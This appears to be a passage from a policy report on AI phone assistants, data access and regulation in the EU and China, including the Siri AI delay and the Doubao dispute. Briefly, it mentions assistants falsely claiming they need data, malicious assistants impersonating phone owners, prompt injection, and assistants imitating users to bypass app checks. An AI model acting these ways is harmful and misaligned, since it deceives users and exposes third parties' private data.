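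Apple supported its complaint with the permission study by Wu and colleagues. No participant gave an assistant the right permissions for every type of data, and 90 percent gave it too many. When the assistant wrongly declared that it needed some data, 78.2 percent of participants shared that data.

Apple also pointed out that one person's consent can put others at risk, and compared relying on that consent to letting a driver decide whether the car should have brakes. Someone who gained access to a phone through a malicious assistant could read other people's data on it and pose as the owner to deceive the owner's contacts.

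These are good arguments, but they also apply to Apple's and Google's own assistants. Siri AI depends on the owner's decision to enable it, and it launched without a simple way to exclude an app. Apple answers that the maker of the operating system has the incentive and the technical means to protect users, while an outside developer may have neither. There is some reason to doubt this, because Google owns its platform too, and by default its reviewers can look at screenshots from Gemini's app automation.

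As an alternative, Apple proposed putting a trusted agent in the operating system between rival assistants and the user's data. A rival assistant might query this agent for the restaurant Ana suggested. The agent would search the chat itself and could return only the restaurant's name, so the rival would never receive the hospital message. The agent could also check actions and ask the user to confirm them.

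This would protect Ana much better than giving every assistant a screenshot. But the rival could do only what Apple's agent understood and allowed, and Apple would learn what people ask its competitors' assistants to do. An independent company could perhaps check that the agent treated every assistant equally, including Siri AI.

The Commission partly addressed its critics' concerns in the final decision. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, compares the decision with the earlier version and finds that certification for the five restricted features is new. To qualify, an assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", including prompt injection. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm.

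The analysis criticises these changes on competition grounds. The conditions are hard to measure, and Google would run the certification itself or approve the bodies that do. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission had said that lawmakers considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access, leaving only system integrity. Giving Google a say over its rivals' trustworthiness is hard to reconcile with that decision.

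Certification still looks better than consent alone for the people whose messages are on the phone. But Google could use it to keep out competitors. The final decision makes this harder for outsiders to notice, because it requires Google to routinely supply a publishable version of only one of its five kinds of progress report.

Google still objected to the ruling, arguing in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already use Android's functions safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the ruling would give outside apps powerful permissions without this safeguard. The Doubao phone is an awkward example for Google because the phone maker itself gave an outside company's assistant exceptionally deep access. Google also gives little weight to the certification conditions, which it will draft.

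The Commission argues that the GDPR and the EU's cybersecurity laws still apply to every assistant, and that people can choose one with better privacy than Gemini. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a July 2026 working paper from the think tank Bruegel, supports the Commission's approach and calls the draft "a substantive and well-targeted intervention".

A choice of assistants could improve privacy for the phone's owner. Google has to let rivals run their own models on the phone under the same conditions as its own, and let them use its Gemini Nano models. A rival could therefore build an assistant that never uploads a screenshot, an option Gemini's screen context doesn't offer. Ana would benefit only if her friend chose that assistant. If her friends each chose a different one, more companies would hold copies of her messages, and she would find it harder to learn which ones.

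### Why EU iPhones don't have Siri AI

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that it would not release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Commission's interpretation of the DMA, which it says would require it to give any assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had designed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, much like the agent in its submission. It proposed to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but says the Commission rejected this and all its other proposals.

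The Commission says the decision was Apple's alone. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". Regnier said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, and he compared the Commission to a police officer who can't excuse a driver from the speed limit.

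Apple and the European Commission are probably describing the same plan, in which Siri AI would have launched immediately and its rivals would have got equal access in stages. Apple sees this as a careful introduction of risky functions, while the Commission sees it as a head start in a new market. They disagree more fundamentally about whether Apple offered anything else of substance. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says that apart from the exemption, Apple developed no concrete proposal that would comply with the law.

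Data protection law doesn't explain the delay, because the GDPR applies to both iPhones and Macs, and people in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac. The Commission has designated the iPhone's operating system under the DMA, but not the Mac's. Siri AI therefore can't read Ana's messages on her friend's iPhone in Berlin, but it might be able to read them on the same friend's Mac.

Apple chief executive Tim Cook discussed the dispute with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reported that Siri AI remained blocked afterwards. Apple still didn't offer it on EU iPhones when it released iOS 27 in September.

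### Separate consent in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. It resembles the GDPR but has no general legal basis like legitimate interests. A company needs consent unless another listed ground applies, such as a contract with the person concerned.

For some uses of personal information, the company needs separate consent, which means that the person agrees to that particular use and not just to a long list of terms. Separate consent is required for using sensitive information, including health, financial accounts and a person's movements, and for giving personal information to another company that will decide for itself how to use it. Someone who tapped "Agree" once while setting up a phone therefore hasn't clearly given valid consent for its assistant to read their bank balance. The company should ask about that specifically and explain why it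 needs the information and how using it could affect the person.

Like the GDPR, the Chinese law exempts people who handle information for personal or family purposes, so Ana's friend would have no duties in China either, but the assistant's provider would. Read literally, the law seems to require Ana's consent for her message and her father's separate consent for the details of his hospital appointment.

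On paper, this protects both of them better than the GDPR does. In practice, an assistant has no sensible way to ask them.

Some Chinese scholars doubt that consent can work at all for these assistants. Wang Yuan, a specialist in data law whom Sacks cites, argues that the provider of an autonomous assistant can't know in advance what it will use the data for, so it can't describe the purpose accurately when it asks for consent. Wang suggests "dynamic" consent, which people could adjust as the uses change, and automatic deletion of the data after a set time, though he too warns against overusing pop-ups.

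### Rules and proposals after the Doubao dispute

In March 2026, three months after the Doubao phone's launch, China had several proposals for assistants but few binding rules written specifically for them, as the table shows.

| Subject | Rule or proposal | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive personal information | Separate consent under the Personal Information Protection Law | Yes |
| Accessibility services | Experts want notice and consent before an assistant turns them on, and switches to control them | No |
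| System-level permissions | No rule stops phone makers from granting them to an assistant | No rule |
| Approval by both user and app | Industry guidelines from December 2025 | No |
| Financial services | A financial technology alliance's recommendations on agents and data | No |
| Payments and transfers | A proposed standard under which the assistant would stop and return control to the user | No |
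| Chat logs and photo albums | A proposal to process them only on the phone | No |

No specific rule covers accessibility services, but an assistant that reads chat logs or bank passwords through them is handling personal information, so the general law applies and some uses can still be unlawful. A rule requiring notice before the assistant turns on the service would be much easier to enforce, because an inspector could check for the notice on the phone without knowing what the company did with the data.

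In China, it is voluntary for assistants to get approval from both the user and the app. The EU will in effect require both approvals in 2027 for access to app functions and stored data on Android. The Chinese guidelines are stricter about assistants imitating the user to get around an app's checks. Europe's measures define screen automation as imitating the user's behaviour, but they require Google to make it available to rivals.

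Requiring the app's approval in every case would seriously limit assistants. Sacks reports that Samsung's Galaxy S26 mainly uses access that 200 leading apps have granted, but that Samsung is also developing a fallback that reads the screen and clicks like a person. Without a similar fallback, an assistant can't help with the many smaller apps whose developers have never considered whether to grant access, or with a large app that refuses.

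Some Chinese experts propose using competition law to deal with the companies' rivalry. They would regulate an assistant such as Doubao as a gatekeeper because it can decide which apps and shops its users reach. In the EU, the gatekeeper is the company that controls the operating system, and it must give rival assistants access to that system.
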